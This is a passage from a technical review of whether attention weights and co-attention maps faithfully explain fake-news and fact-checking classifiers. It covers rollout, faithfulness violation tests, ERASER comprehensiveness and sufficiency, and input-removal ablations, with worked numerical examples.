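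The researchers' conclusion that the MPQA weights are worse than a random baseline is less certain than the failure itself. They expect a random baseline to have a mass-needed of 0.5, which holds only when the weights are nearly equal. If four words in a 30-word sentence share all the attention, a randomly chosen word has an average mass-needed of 0.87, so 0.688 would be better than chance. Checking words in random order would also take 17 probes on average in a 33-word sentence. Whether or not the weights are worse than random, someone who has to check about 17 words to find the most influential one gains little from the attention map.

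The researchers suspect that the annotations caused the difference between the datasets. Marked passages average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA, where they include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". These extra words can't easily account for 17 probes. If the attention matched a marked passage of five words and the model relied on one of them, a reader would find it within five probes. More likely, the model often relied on words outside the passage, or its attention on new sentences didn't match the annotations well. Redundancy could also contribute by making a minor word appear the most influential.

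People approved of the maps on MPQA even though the weights failed the faithfulness test, so higher human ratings, including crowd workers' ratings of dEFEND's comments, are not evidence of faithfulness. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that, for a convolutional text classifier, people judged explanations from attention trained on annotations to be better than those from ordinary attention. This result is also about plausibility. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) measures faithfulness separately from plausibility, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

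In a false-content classifier, training attention to match human annotations could hide a shortcut. Suppose fact-checkers mark the false claim in each training article, and the model learns to put its attention there. A recurrent encoder could still carry the website's name from the by-line into the vector at the claim. The attention weights would then match the fact-checkers' marks, as the training penalty requires, but the name could still determine the label.

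### Applying these methods to two inputs

The fake-news detector in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020) combines four classifiers. One of them takes only headlines and displays attention as its explanation. A headline is a single short text, like a sentence in SST, so tying or word scores would be easy to try on that classifier.

The evidence is weaker for models that take two texts as input. Mohankumar and colleagues tested their conicity penalty on pairs of questions from Quora and on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In both tasks, the model used one text to set the attention weights on the other, but not the reverse. The penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on the Quora questions and 1.3 points on SNLI. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on the Quora questions.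 On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51, although a divergence measure showed slightly better agreement. Annotators still preferred the attention maps from the model trained with the penalty for 62.2% of the SNLI pairs they compared.

The methods also suit some parts of dEFEND better than others. Its second recurrent network turns each sentence vector $v_i$ into a vector $s_i$ of the same length, so a developer could penalise the distance between them, as tying does for words. The comments don't need this, because no network mixes information between them. Word scores could help within sentences and comments or in GCAN's tweets, but they can't directly scale dEFEND's sentence ranking. That would require a learned score for each sentence, and most sentences appear only once.

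Even if tying worked perfectly, so that each vector contained only its own sentence or comment, the comments would still affect the sentence weights through the affinity matrix.

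## Attention in transformers, with many layers and effects in both directions

dEFEND and the detectors modelled on it apply an attention layer or two to the output of a separate encoder. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's language models, the encoder itself is built from attention layers. Most tests of attention in transformers have used questions about pictures or short texts, so they apply to false-content classifiers only by analogy. A 2025 fact-checking system and a 2026 study of how language models judge claims come closer.

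### No single weight for each word

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each position. In every layer, each position updates its vector using a weighted average over all the positions. Several attention heads compute these averages in parallel, each with its own weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 128 tokens produces 144 tables of 128 by 128 weights, or about 2.4 million numbers. A developer who wants a map with one colour per word has to decide how to reduce them. One option is to average the heads in the last layer and display only the weights used by the position whose vector goes to the classifier.

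By the last layer, the positions have exchanged information many times. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Above the third layer, the attention weights of the position used for classification were almost uniform. They also blanked out each token in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, the Spearman correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last.

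Their correction, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds its weighted average to the vector already at a position, so each position keeps part of its own information. Rollout assumes that it keeps half. If $W^{(l)}$ is the table of weights in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and $I$ is the table in which every position attends only to itself, then

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

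The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of token $j$ has reached position $i$ along all the paths through the $L$ layers.

Suppose a two-layer classifier labels an article false. In the second layer, the classifying position gives a weight of 0.8 to "shocking", 0.1 to the website's name in the by-line and 0.1 to itself. In the first layer, the position of "shocking" gives 0.9 to the website's name and 0.1 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. A map of the last layer gives "shocking" eight times the weight of the website's name, but rollout gives "shocking" 0.22 and the website's name 0.23.

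On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On film-review sentences, with a smaller relative of BERT, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout also leaves out everything a transformer does besides attention, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention would pass information on, not of how the vectors actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, for image classifiers, that rollout estimates each input's contribution regardless of which class has the highest score. An editor who asked for the evidence for "false" would therefore get the same map as one who asked for the evidence for "true".

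Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for a different omission. An attention head multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the input vector, so its output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

A high weight on a short vector adds little, so "Attention is Not Only a Weight" measures the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$. In BERT, over 992 passages from Wikipedia, commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages had high weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This is a good reason not to trust a BERT attention map that highlights punctuation. But a length is never negative, so it can't show whether a vector pushes the score towards "false" or "true".

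### High weights on evidence against the label

Imagine a classifier that labels an article about a mayor's speech false with a probability of 0.77. To keep the arithmetic small, let the label depend only on three comments, with $\theta \cdot c_j$ as comment $j$'s effect on the score for "false" before weighting:

| Comment | Weight | $\theta \cdot c_j$ | Probability of "false" without it | Gradient × weight |
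|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was there, and the mayor did say this | 0.6 | −1 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
| The official transcript has no such remark | 0.3 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.320 |
| First! | 0.1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |

The comment with the highest weight defends the article. An attention map would rank it as the top reason for "false", although the classifier is more confident in that label without it. The high weight may be sensible, since the comment is an eyewitness account and relevant to the claim, but a weight can't show whether the comment supports the claim or disputes it.

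Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for such cases. They argue that a faithful explanation must get two things right, namely how much an item matters and whether it supports the predicted label or opposes it. Earlier tests had checked only the first. Theirs checks the second in four steps:

1. Run the model on the input $x$ and note the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and its probability $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$.
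2. Find the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign.
3. Remove that item, run the model again, and compute the loss of confidence, $\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$.
4. Count a violation if the explanation weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs.

Attention weights are never negative, so they violate the test whenever removing the top item makes the model more confident. In the example, removing the eyewitness gives $\Delta C = 0.77 - 0.99 = -0.22$, a violation. Multiplying each weight by its gradient ranks the transcript comment first, with a positive score. Removing that comment gives $\Delta C = 0.47$, so this explanation passes. This method gives the eyewitness a negative score, which a map could show in another colour.

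Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets covering sentiment, news topics, duplicate questions, sentence entailment, question answering and questions about pictures. None has labels for false content. For text, they combined recurrent or convolutional encoders with one of two kinds of attention. For pictures, they used two models with ordinary attention and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. LXMERT is the closest to co-attention because words attend to picture regions and regions attend to words. They removed items in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of inputs with a violation.

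| Explanation | Ordinary attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weight | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Relevance passed back to the last layer | – | 46.1 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | – | 26.5 |
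| Attention × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

In the transformers, the item with the most attention was hardly more likely to support the answer than an item picked at random. Rollout and vector lengths were only slightly better, as expected, because these scores have no sign. Attention multiplied by its gradient did best in both groups, but even the version that covers all layers gave the wrong direction of effect for about one input in five.

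The two columns are hard to compare because the transformers answered only questions about pictures. BUTD, an ordinary attention model for the same task, had violations for about 40% of inputs, so much of the difference may come from the task. Depth probably also contributes. When Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models for restaurant and film reviews, violations increased under almost every method.

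They attribute the success of attention × gradient largely to its sign. To check, they multiplied the attention weights by only the sign of the gradient, or by only its size, and again recorded the percentage of violations:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
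| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The sign of the gradient clearly helps, but its size alone helps at least as much. The size-only version, like plain attention, can't be negative, so its advantage must come from ranking a different item first, one that the prediction depends on more. A developer who coloured the existing attention map by sign would get only part of the benefit.

More familiar tests can miss these violations. On the transformers, plain attention scored slightly better on comprehensiveness than last-layer attention × gradient (0.136 against 0.127), despite having far more violations. Comprehensiveness averages the effects of removing the top 5% to 50% of items, so when one opposing item is ranked at the top, the supporting items below it hide its effect.

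The violation test is also limited because it counts only the direction of a change. If removing the top item raises the probability by 0.001, that is as much a violation as a rise of 0.2. When no single item matters much, the direction is close to random, and some of the 45% may be violations of this kind. A violation also doesn't prove that the item argues against the label. Sentence 1 of the three-sentence article would count as a violation, although it adds slightly to the score for "false". This hardly matters for the editor's question, since the article would have done no better without the highlighted sentence, but it does matter to a fact-checker who wants to know which comments dispute the story.

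### Attention maps for language models

Developers of fact-checking systems still examine attention weights. In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) prompt a large language model to sort the evidence about a claim into supporting and refuting sentences, and to write a justification for each side. A smaller transformer then predicts the label from the claim and both justifications. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.88 on a dataset with three labels, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier system. They report that the smaller models' attention was higher on appropriate keywords and factual details for claims labelled clearly true or false, but scattered for borderline labels such as "half-true".

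Calling a keyword appropriate is a judgement about plausibility. Attention weights also have no sign, which in this design is a problem for every claim, because the input always contains a case for each side. A phrase from the supporting justification could have a high weight in a decision of "false", as the eyewitness comment does. Scattered attention on a half-true claim might even be accurate, if the model needed evidence from both justifications.

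In language models that generate text, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will therefore favour the beginning of the text unless someone corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on such a model, using questions whose answers appear in a passage. Rollout's mean average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect on the output.

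Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, propose a score that measures how consistently a token receives attention across layers, instead of summing over all paths as rollout does. For each word the model generates, they take the highest weight that any head in a layer gives to an input token. They multiply this weight by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer with no attention doesn't reduce the score to zero, and then multiply the results across layers. Over three layers, a token with top weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.216, while one with 0.9, 0 and 0.1 scores 0.052. They then express each score as a number of standard deviations from the average token.

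They tested it on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose answers all appear word for word in the passage. Success at finding the answer is scored from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is the difference in how well the model's output is preserved when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first and when the highest-ranked are removed first.

| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
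| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP (relevance passed back through the network) | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |

The more important result, on faithfulness, suggests that attention weights alone, combined in the right way, can rank tokens about as well as a method that traces the output back through the whole network. This takes 11% more memory than running the model without any explanation, compared with 33% for AttnLRP. The score for finding the answer overstates how well every method performs, because it uses whichever generated word gave the best result, and a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't pick that word.

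Attention is well suited to copying an answer out of a passage, but a classifier that labels content "false" doesn't copy its verdict from the text. The sign of the consistency score also doesn't show whether a token counted for or against the answer. A token at −1 only had less persistent attention than average.

### Changing the attention and checking the answer

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) shifted language models' attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, on the theory that such tokens help a model retain earlier text. They added a constant to those tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant raised mean attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short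 distances and losses at longer ones cancelled out. LLaMA-3B did worse, but that result rests on two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without causing it.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they report the effects as changes in "degradation". Their only formula for degradation uses attention weights, not predictions, so it is unclear how much the experiment shows about behaviour. In a separate test, the models had to recall a name from about 80 tokens earlier. OPT-1.3B ranked it above three distractors in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya's measurements show attention falling off less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so its better recall is what one would expect from attention, though they present it as the opposite.

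Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, study a task much closer to detecting false content. They gave ten language models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believes X. The correct answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they judge whether X is true instead. When X was false, all ten models attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the difference was significant in nine.

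To test whether attention to the claim causes the error, as those weights might suggest, Nguyen and Salim lowered the attention scores between the answer and the claim in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered the scores by 2, which shrinks each of these weights to about 14% of its size before the softmax rescales them. Correct answers about false claims rose from 59% to 71%. In Qwen 3.5 9B, accuracy over true and false claims together rose by less than a point, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. The same pattern in the weights therefore accompanied a clear causal effect in only one of the ten models.

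As a control, Nguyen and Salim asked the models whether each claim was true, which is the task of a false-content classifier. Reducing attention to the claim in the same way lowered Llama's accuracy on false claims only from 83% to 80%. The model needs the claim to judge it, but they left the attention between the other tokens of the prompt unchanged, so later positions could still collect information about the claim and pass it to the answer. A low weight on a claim is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it.

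### Attention and leave-one-out on the same sentence pairs

In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) compare several explanations on the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. The paper is mainly about a transformer for optical and quantum hardware, but they also trained an ordinary transformer with two layers of two heads each. The ordinary transformer judges whether one sentence follows from the other and is right 77% of the time. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified each correct answer. The table gives percentages for the ordinary transformer over three training runs.

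| Ranking | Answer changes without the top word | Answer changes without the five lowest words | Top words that annotators highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers and heads | 34 | 5 | 54 |
| Attention × gradient | 40 | 4 | 55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32 | 10 | 46 |
| Gradient × input | 14 | 29 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out | 55 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Random | 5–6 | 19–20 | 35 |

Attention does far better than chance here, but it was close to random on VisualBERT and LXMERT. Liu and colleagues used weights from the last layer only, while the weights here are averaged over both layers of a much smaller model, and the texts are short. The two studies also use different measures, since a decision flip requires a large effect and a violation requires only an effect in the wrong direction.

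Leave-one-out scores highest partly because it ranks words by the same deletions that the test performs. Its 55% is also the highest possible score, since only 55% of pairs contain a word whose deletion alone changes the answer. Attention × gradient reaches 72% of that maximum and plain attention 61%. Leave-one-out takes little compute on texts this short, so a developer has little reason to use either of the other two. The version of attention × gradient that Tongloy and colleagues used sets negative products to zero, so it would drop the eyewitness comment from the map rather than mark it as evidence for the article.

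Judging by the last column would have led to a different choice. Attention matches annotators' highlights better than leave-one-out does, but deleting the top word by attention changes far fewer answers than deleting the top word by leave-one-out. Ranking the tokens from last to first, without a model, matches the highlights even better, at 59%, but deleting the first token in that ranking changes the answer in only 6% to 8% of pairs.

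## How to test a co-attention map in a false-content classifier

A co-attention map suggests that a classifier compared two texts, such as an article and its comments or a claim and the evidence about it. The crudest check is to remove one of the texts. If a classifier labels claims just as well from the evidence alone, it has probably not learned to compare the two.

### Removing a whole input

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima tried this in *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) on claims from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact (13,581 claims with six labels) and Snopes (5,069 claims with five). Their evidence was the text snippets of Google's top ten results for each claim, leaving out results from the site that had checked it. They trained an LSTM model, a BERT model and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees and here used word counts. The first two use attention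 to weight the ten snippets. The table gives macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores.

| Classifier and data | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snopes | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM, Snopes | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT, Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| Random forest, PolitiFact | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM, PolitiFact | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
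| BERT, PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

Evidence alone is best or ties for best in five of the six rows. The LSTM is the most informative case because it gained nothing from the claim by this measure, even though its design includes the difference and the product of the claim and snippet vectors, which should make comparison easy.

Accuracy on Snopes is an exception, since all three classifiers were more accurate with both inputs. BERT reached 0.556, but Snopes had rated 64.3% of the claims false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than any of them.

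Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search results alone contain a strong signal, which a model can exploit without using the claim. For example, a search for a false claim might return articles from other sites that debunk it. They point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same evidence, in which case a model that doesn't use the claim can't label both correctly.

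Their BERT results suggest a different shortcut, which is to rely mostly on the wording of the claim. On Snopes, BERT with both the claim and the evidence snippets correctly labeled 74.7% of the false claims, 26.4% of the mixed ones and 37.9% of the true ones. With the claim alone, the figures were almost the same, at 74.6%, 25.6% and 37.9%. With the evidence alone, they were 64.8%, 37.6% and 55.9%. Removing the snippets one after another also hardly lowered the score of BERT with both inputs. A map of its weights on the snippets would not show how little the snippets affected its predictions.

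Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in a second paper titled *Automatic Fake News Detection*, repeated the comparison for BERT with the labels merged into three. Adding the claim lowered macro F1 from 0.298 to 0.295 on Snopes and from 0.320 to 0.282 on PolitiFact. They suspected that the model was responding to the style of the evidence, so they removed some of it. When they kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, adding the claim raised F1 on Snopes from 0.294 to 0.340. None of their changes made the claim useful on PolitiFact.

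Kelk and colleagues take the gain on Snopes as a sign of reasoning, but the classifier may have added a hint from the claim to a hint from the evidence without comparing the two texts. Hansen's BERT did almost as well on Snopes from the claim alone as from the evidence alone, so the wording of a claim clearly helps to predict its label. A better test would replace the claim with its opposite and leave the evidence unchanged. A classifier that compares the claim with the evidence should then usually change its label.

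Leaving out a baseline that uses only the evidence can hide the problem. Vo and Lee (2021), in *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection*, built a detector that weights the words of web articles and then the articles themselves. On Snopes it reached a macro F1 of 0.787, compared with 0.631 for the best classifier that used only the claim. All seven of their baselines use the claim, either alone or with the articles, so the comparison can't show how well a classifier would do with the articles alone.

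These findings are about claims and search results, so they apply to articles and comments only by analogy. Like those of dEFEND's ablation study, they come from comparing separately trained models, so they can't explain why one article got its label. A developer who wants to explain that label has to use the same trained model and change the article.

### Splitting the score into signed contributions

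dEFEND's last layer makes part of this work easy, because it is linear up to the softmax. With two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between the score for "fake" and the score for "real". That difference is itself linear in the sentence summary $\hat{s}$ and the comment summary $\hat{c}$, so there are vectors $u$ and $v$ and a constant $b$ with

$$z = u \cdot \hat{s} + v \cdot \hat{c} + b, \qquad P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

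To get $u$ and $v$, subtract the "real" column of $W_f$ from the "fake" column and cut the result in half. The constant $b$ is the difference between the two offsets. Since each summary is a weighted sum, the score splits exactly:

$$z = \sum_i a_i^s\,(u \cdot s_i) + \sum_j a_j^c\,(v \cdot c_j) + b$$

The number $u \cdot s_i$ or $v \cdot c_j$ is the item's push toward "false" before weighting. Multiplying it by the item's attention weight gives the item's signed contribution. Anyone who computes this for dEFEND should first check which output stands for "fake", because Shu and colleagues code fake news as 0 when they define the task and as 1 when they describe the output layer. Mixing up the two would reverse the sign of every contribution.

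Lu and Li's GCAN has no such exact split because its last layers are non-linear. Vo and Lee's detector does have one, at least according to their published equations. Its document vectors also join an article's text to a learned vector for its publisher, so each contribution divides further into parts from the text and the publisher. The attention weights combine these two parts, but a developer could use the split to see whether the detector counted an article as evidence because of its contents or because of where it appeared.

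Here is an invented example for a detector like dEFEND, with two sentences, three comments and a constant of 0. The last column gives the probability of "false" after removing the item and rescaling the other weights on its side, as Serrano and Smith did.

| Item | Weight | Push | Signed contribution | P(false) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.794 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
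| Comment 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.765 |
| Comment 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.555 |
| Comment 3 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 | 0.801 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, which gives a probability of 0.717 that the article is false. A map would highlight sentence 1 and comment 1, but removing either makes the classifier more confident that the article is false. Comment 2 supports the label most, although it has only 30% of the comment weight.

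Like sentence 1 in the three-sentence article, comment 1 adds slightly to the score for "false", yet the score rises without it. Suppose a comment has weight $a$ and push $p$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the weighted average push of all the comments, which is 0.35 here. Removing the comment changes the score by

$$\Delta z = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(\bar{p} - p)$$

For comment 1, the change is $0.5/0.5 \times (0.35 - 0.1) = 0.25$, which raises the score from 0.93 to 1.18. A comment therefore supports "false", meaning that removing it lowers the score, only if its push is above the average.

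The signed contribution shows how the score was made up, but an editor who wants to know whether the article would have passed without a comment needs the last column. The contributions also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Raising every comment's push by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 would leave the classifier's output unchanged for every article that has comments, because the comment weights sum to 1. Comment 1's contribution would rise from 0.05 to 0.55, but the effect of removing it would stay the same, because $\bar{p}$ and $p$ would rise by the same amount.

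The pushes also limit how much attention can affect the score. Whatever the weights on this article's sentences and comments, the sentence part of the score stays between 0.4 and 1.0 and the comment part between −1.5 and 2.0. Changing the sentence weights alone can only move the probability between 0.679 and 0.794, which cannot flip the label. That range could be very narrow in a detector whose recurrent encoder has made all the sentence vectors similar. A developer can calculate the range from the pushes before studying any map.

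### When a comment changes the weights on sentences

In dEFEND, the comments help set the sentence weights through the affinity matrix, so removing a comment can change those weights, which the example has so far held fixed. Suppose deleting comment 2 also shifts the sentence weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of "false" then falls to 0.526 instead of 0.555.

A researcher can measure how much of the fall comes from each route by running the co-attention layer with and without the comment, saving both sets of sentence weights, and combining each set with both versions of the comment summary. Each cell gives the score, with the probability in brackets.

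| | Sentence weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sentence weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 2 in the comment summary | 0.93 (0.717) | 0.81 (0.692) |
| Comment 2 removed from the summary | 0.22 (0.555) | 0.10 (0.526) |

Removing comment 2 from the summary lowers the score by 0.71, and the change in the sentence weights lowers it by another 0.12. These two effects add up exactly in the score but not in the probability, so the score is better to report. Comment 2's weight of 0.3 gives no information about the 0.12 drop.

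This calculation is exact for comments, because deleting one doesn't change the vectors or scores of the others. But deleting a sentence changes the vectors of its neighbours through the recurrent encoder. It also changes the weights on comments, through those vectors and the affinity matrix. Setting the sentence's attention weight to zero misses both effects, so the researcher should also delete the sentence from the text and rerun the whole model. The difference between the two results is the sentence's effect on the label through the rest of the article and the comments.

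The split also shows that in dEFEND, the article and its comments interact only through the attention weights. A sentence's push depends only on the article, and a comment's push depends only on that comment. If a comment disputes a sentence, the match between them can change how much weight each gets, but it can't turn a sentence that pushes toward "real" into one that pushes toward "false".

A direct way to test whether the interaction between comments and sentences matters for a given article is to compute the sentence weights with comments from another story, but keep the original comment summary for the last step. If the score hardly moves, the article's own comments had little specific influence on the sentence weights that mattered for the label, even if the map pairs comments with sentences neatly. The test would need several replacement stories, since one might happen to produce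 similar weights. Ideally, these stories would have the same label as the original and about as many comments.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Once someone has removed items from many articles, the results need a common score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, define two. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted label for input $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the input that the explanation selects. Then

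$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the selected part. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident once the supposed reason was gone, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive for a real reason.

Sufficiency is ambiguous when a classifier takes two inputs. Keeping only comment 1 could mean removing the other comments but leaving the article, or removing the article as well. The table shows both versions for the invented example, with the sentence weights fixed if the article stays and the sentence summary set to zero if it is removed.

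| Comment | Weight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency, article kept | Sufficiency, article removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.048 | 0.053 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.162 | −0.212 | −0.164 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.084 | 0.432 | 0.535 |

Comment 1 fails on comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency of 0.053 looks good. When it is the only comment, the probability of "false" falls only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.664.

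Most of that comes from sources other than comment 1. The sentences contribute 0.58 of the remaining score of 0.68. The two removed comments also partly cancelled each other, contributing 0.60 and −0.30, so removing both changes the score little. With no comments (a comment summary of zero), the probability would be 0.641 and the sufficiency 0.076. Comment 1 improves on an empty list by only 0.023. Any sufficiency score for a co-attention map needs to be compared with the score for an empty list, and preferably with the score for a randomly chosen comment too.

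An average can also hide failures. If removing the top comment lowers the probability by 0.2 for half the articles and raises it by 0.1 for the rest, mean comprehensiveness is 0.05, which looks acceptable. Alongside the mean, a developer should report how often comprehensiveness is negative, much as the faithfulness violation test does.

ERASER includes one dataset close to false content, FEVER, which consists of claims to check against source texts. DeYoung and colleagues kept only the claims that the texts support or refute. Their classifier put an attention layer on top of BERT and an LSTM, without co-attention, and reached an F1 of 0.870. They removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens under each ranking and averaged the results. The last column measures agreement with the passages that annotators marked as evidence, where higher is better.

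| Ranking on FEVER | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

By these measures, attention is indistinguishable from a random ranking. On film reviews, attention scored 0.129 for comprehensiveness with the same kind of classifier, more than twice the random ranking's 0.058, so the sentiment result would have predicted the result for claims poorly. LIME scores far higher than attention on FEVER, probably in part because LIME, like leave-one-out, hides words and reruns the model, as the measures do. That doesn't make the scores wrong, since the editor wants to know the effect of hiding words.

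DeYoung and colleagues also tested a two-model design like that of Jain, Pinter and colleagues. One BERT model selects sentences, and a second labels the claim from those sentences alone. On FEVER, this design reached an F1 of 0.877, slightly above the attention model. A developer with similar data might therefore use it to avoid the question of faithfulness altogether, though the first model needs training examples in which people have marked the evidence.

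### When the shortened text is unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on texts with parts removed. If an article says that the mayor resigned and then "He denied it the next day", deleting the first sentence leaves "He" and "it" with nothing to refer to. The model's output may change because the remaining text is odd, regardless of what the deleted sentence contributed.

One answer is to retrain the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their scores, which reuse the trained model, with ROAR, a method from Hooker and colleagues (2019) that retrains after each round of removal. The new model has learned from texts with similar gaps, so such texts are no longer unlike its training data. If its accuracy drops sharply, the removed items must have held information that the rest of the text did not.

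Retraining has the same weakness as ablation studies, however, because the new model isn't the one whose map is being tested. One example is the classifier that relies on a website's name in the by-line. If a researcher deletes the name from every article and retrains, the new classifier may learn to use the site's lurid language instead and be just as accurate. That would suggest the name hadn't mattered, even though the original classifier relied on it for every article. Repeating the process in stages, with a new ranking after each retraining, would eventually remove the lurid language too. This gives a better estimate of where the information is in the dataset, but is still little help in explaining one disputed label.

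The objection is much weaker for comments. Stories differ widely in how many comments they have, so a story with 216 comments is as normal as one with 217, and removing a comment leaves no gap in the text of the others. But Shu and colleagues trained dEFEND only on stories with at least three comments, so testing the sufficiency of a single comment by itself gives the model an input outside that range. Keeping the comment with a few randomly chosen others, and averaging over many such draws, would avoid this.

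GCAN always fills 40 retweeter places, so when a researcher deletes one retweeter, the next in line or a resampled one takes the place, and the test measures the effect of a replacement instead of a removal. The researcher should repeat the test with several replacements before attributing a change in the prediction to the person who was removed.

The objection is strongest for sentences. A tester can compare the deletion with others that do similar damage, such as removing a random sentence of about the same length. If removing the highlighted sentence lowers the probability of "false" by 0.15 and removing others lowers it by 0.14 on average, there is little evidence that the highlighted sentence is the reason for the label. A developer who hasn't finished training could also delete random sentences and comments from the training articles, so that the model learns to handle gaps before testing.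 The test would then apply to the deployed model, although that model might be slightly less accurate.

### Attribution methods on other text and on fake news

A developer who finds that a map fails can rank the items by an attribution method instead. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared several of these methods on film reviews, sentiment in tweets, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored each method on properties such as faithfulness, agreement with annotators and consistency between similar cases. Gradient-based methods did best overall, but the study included no data on false content and didn't test attention weights.

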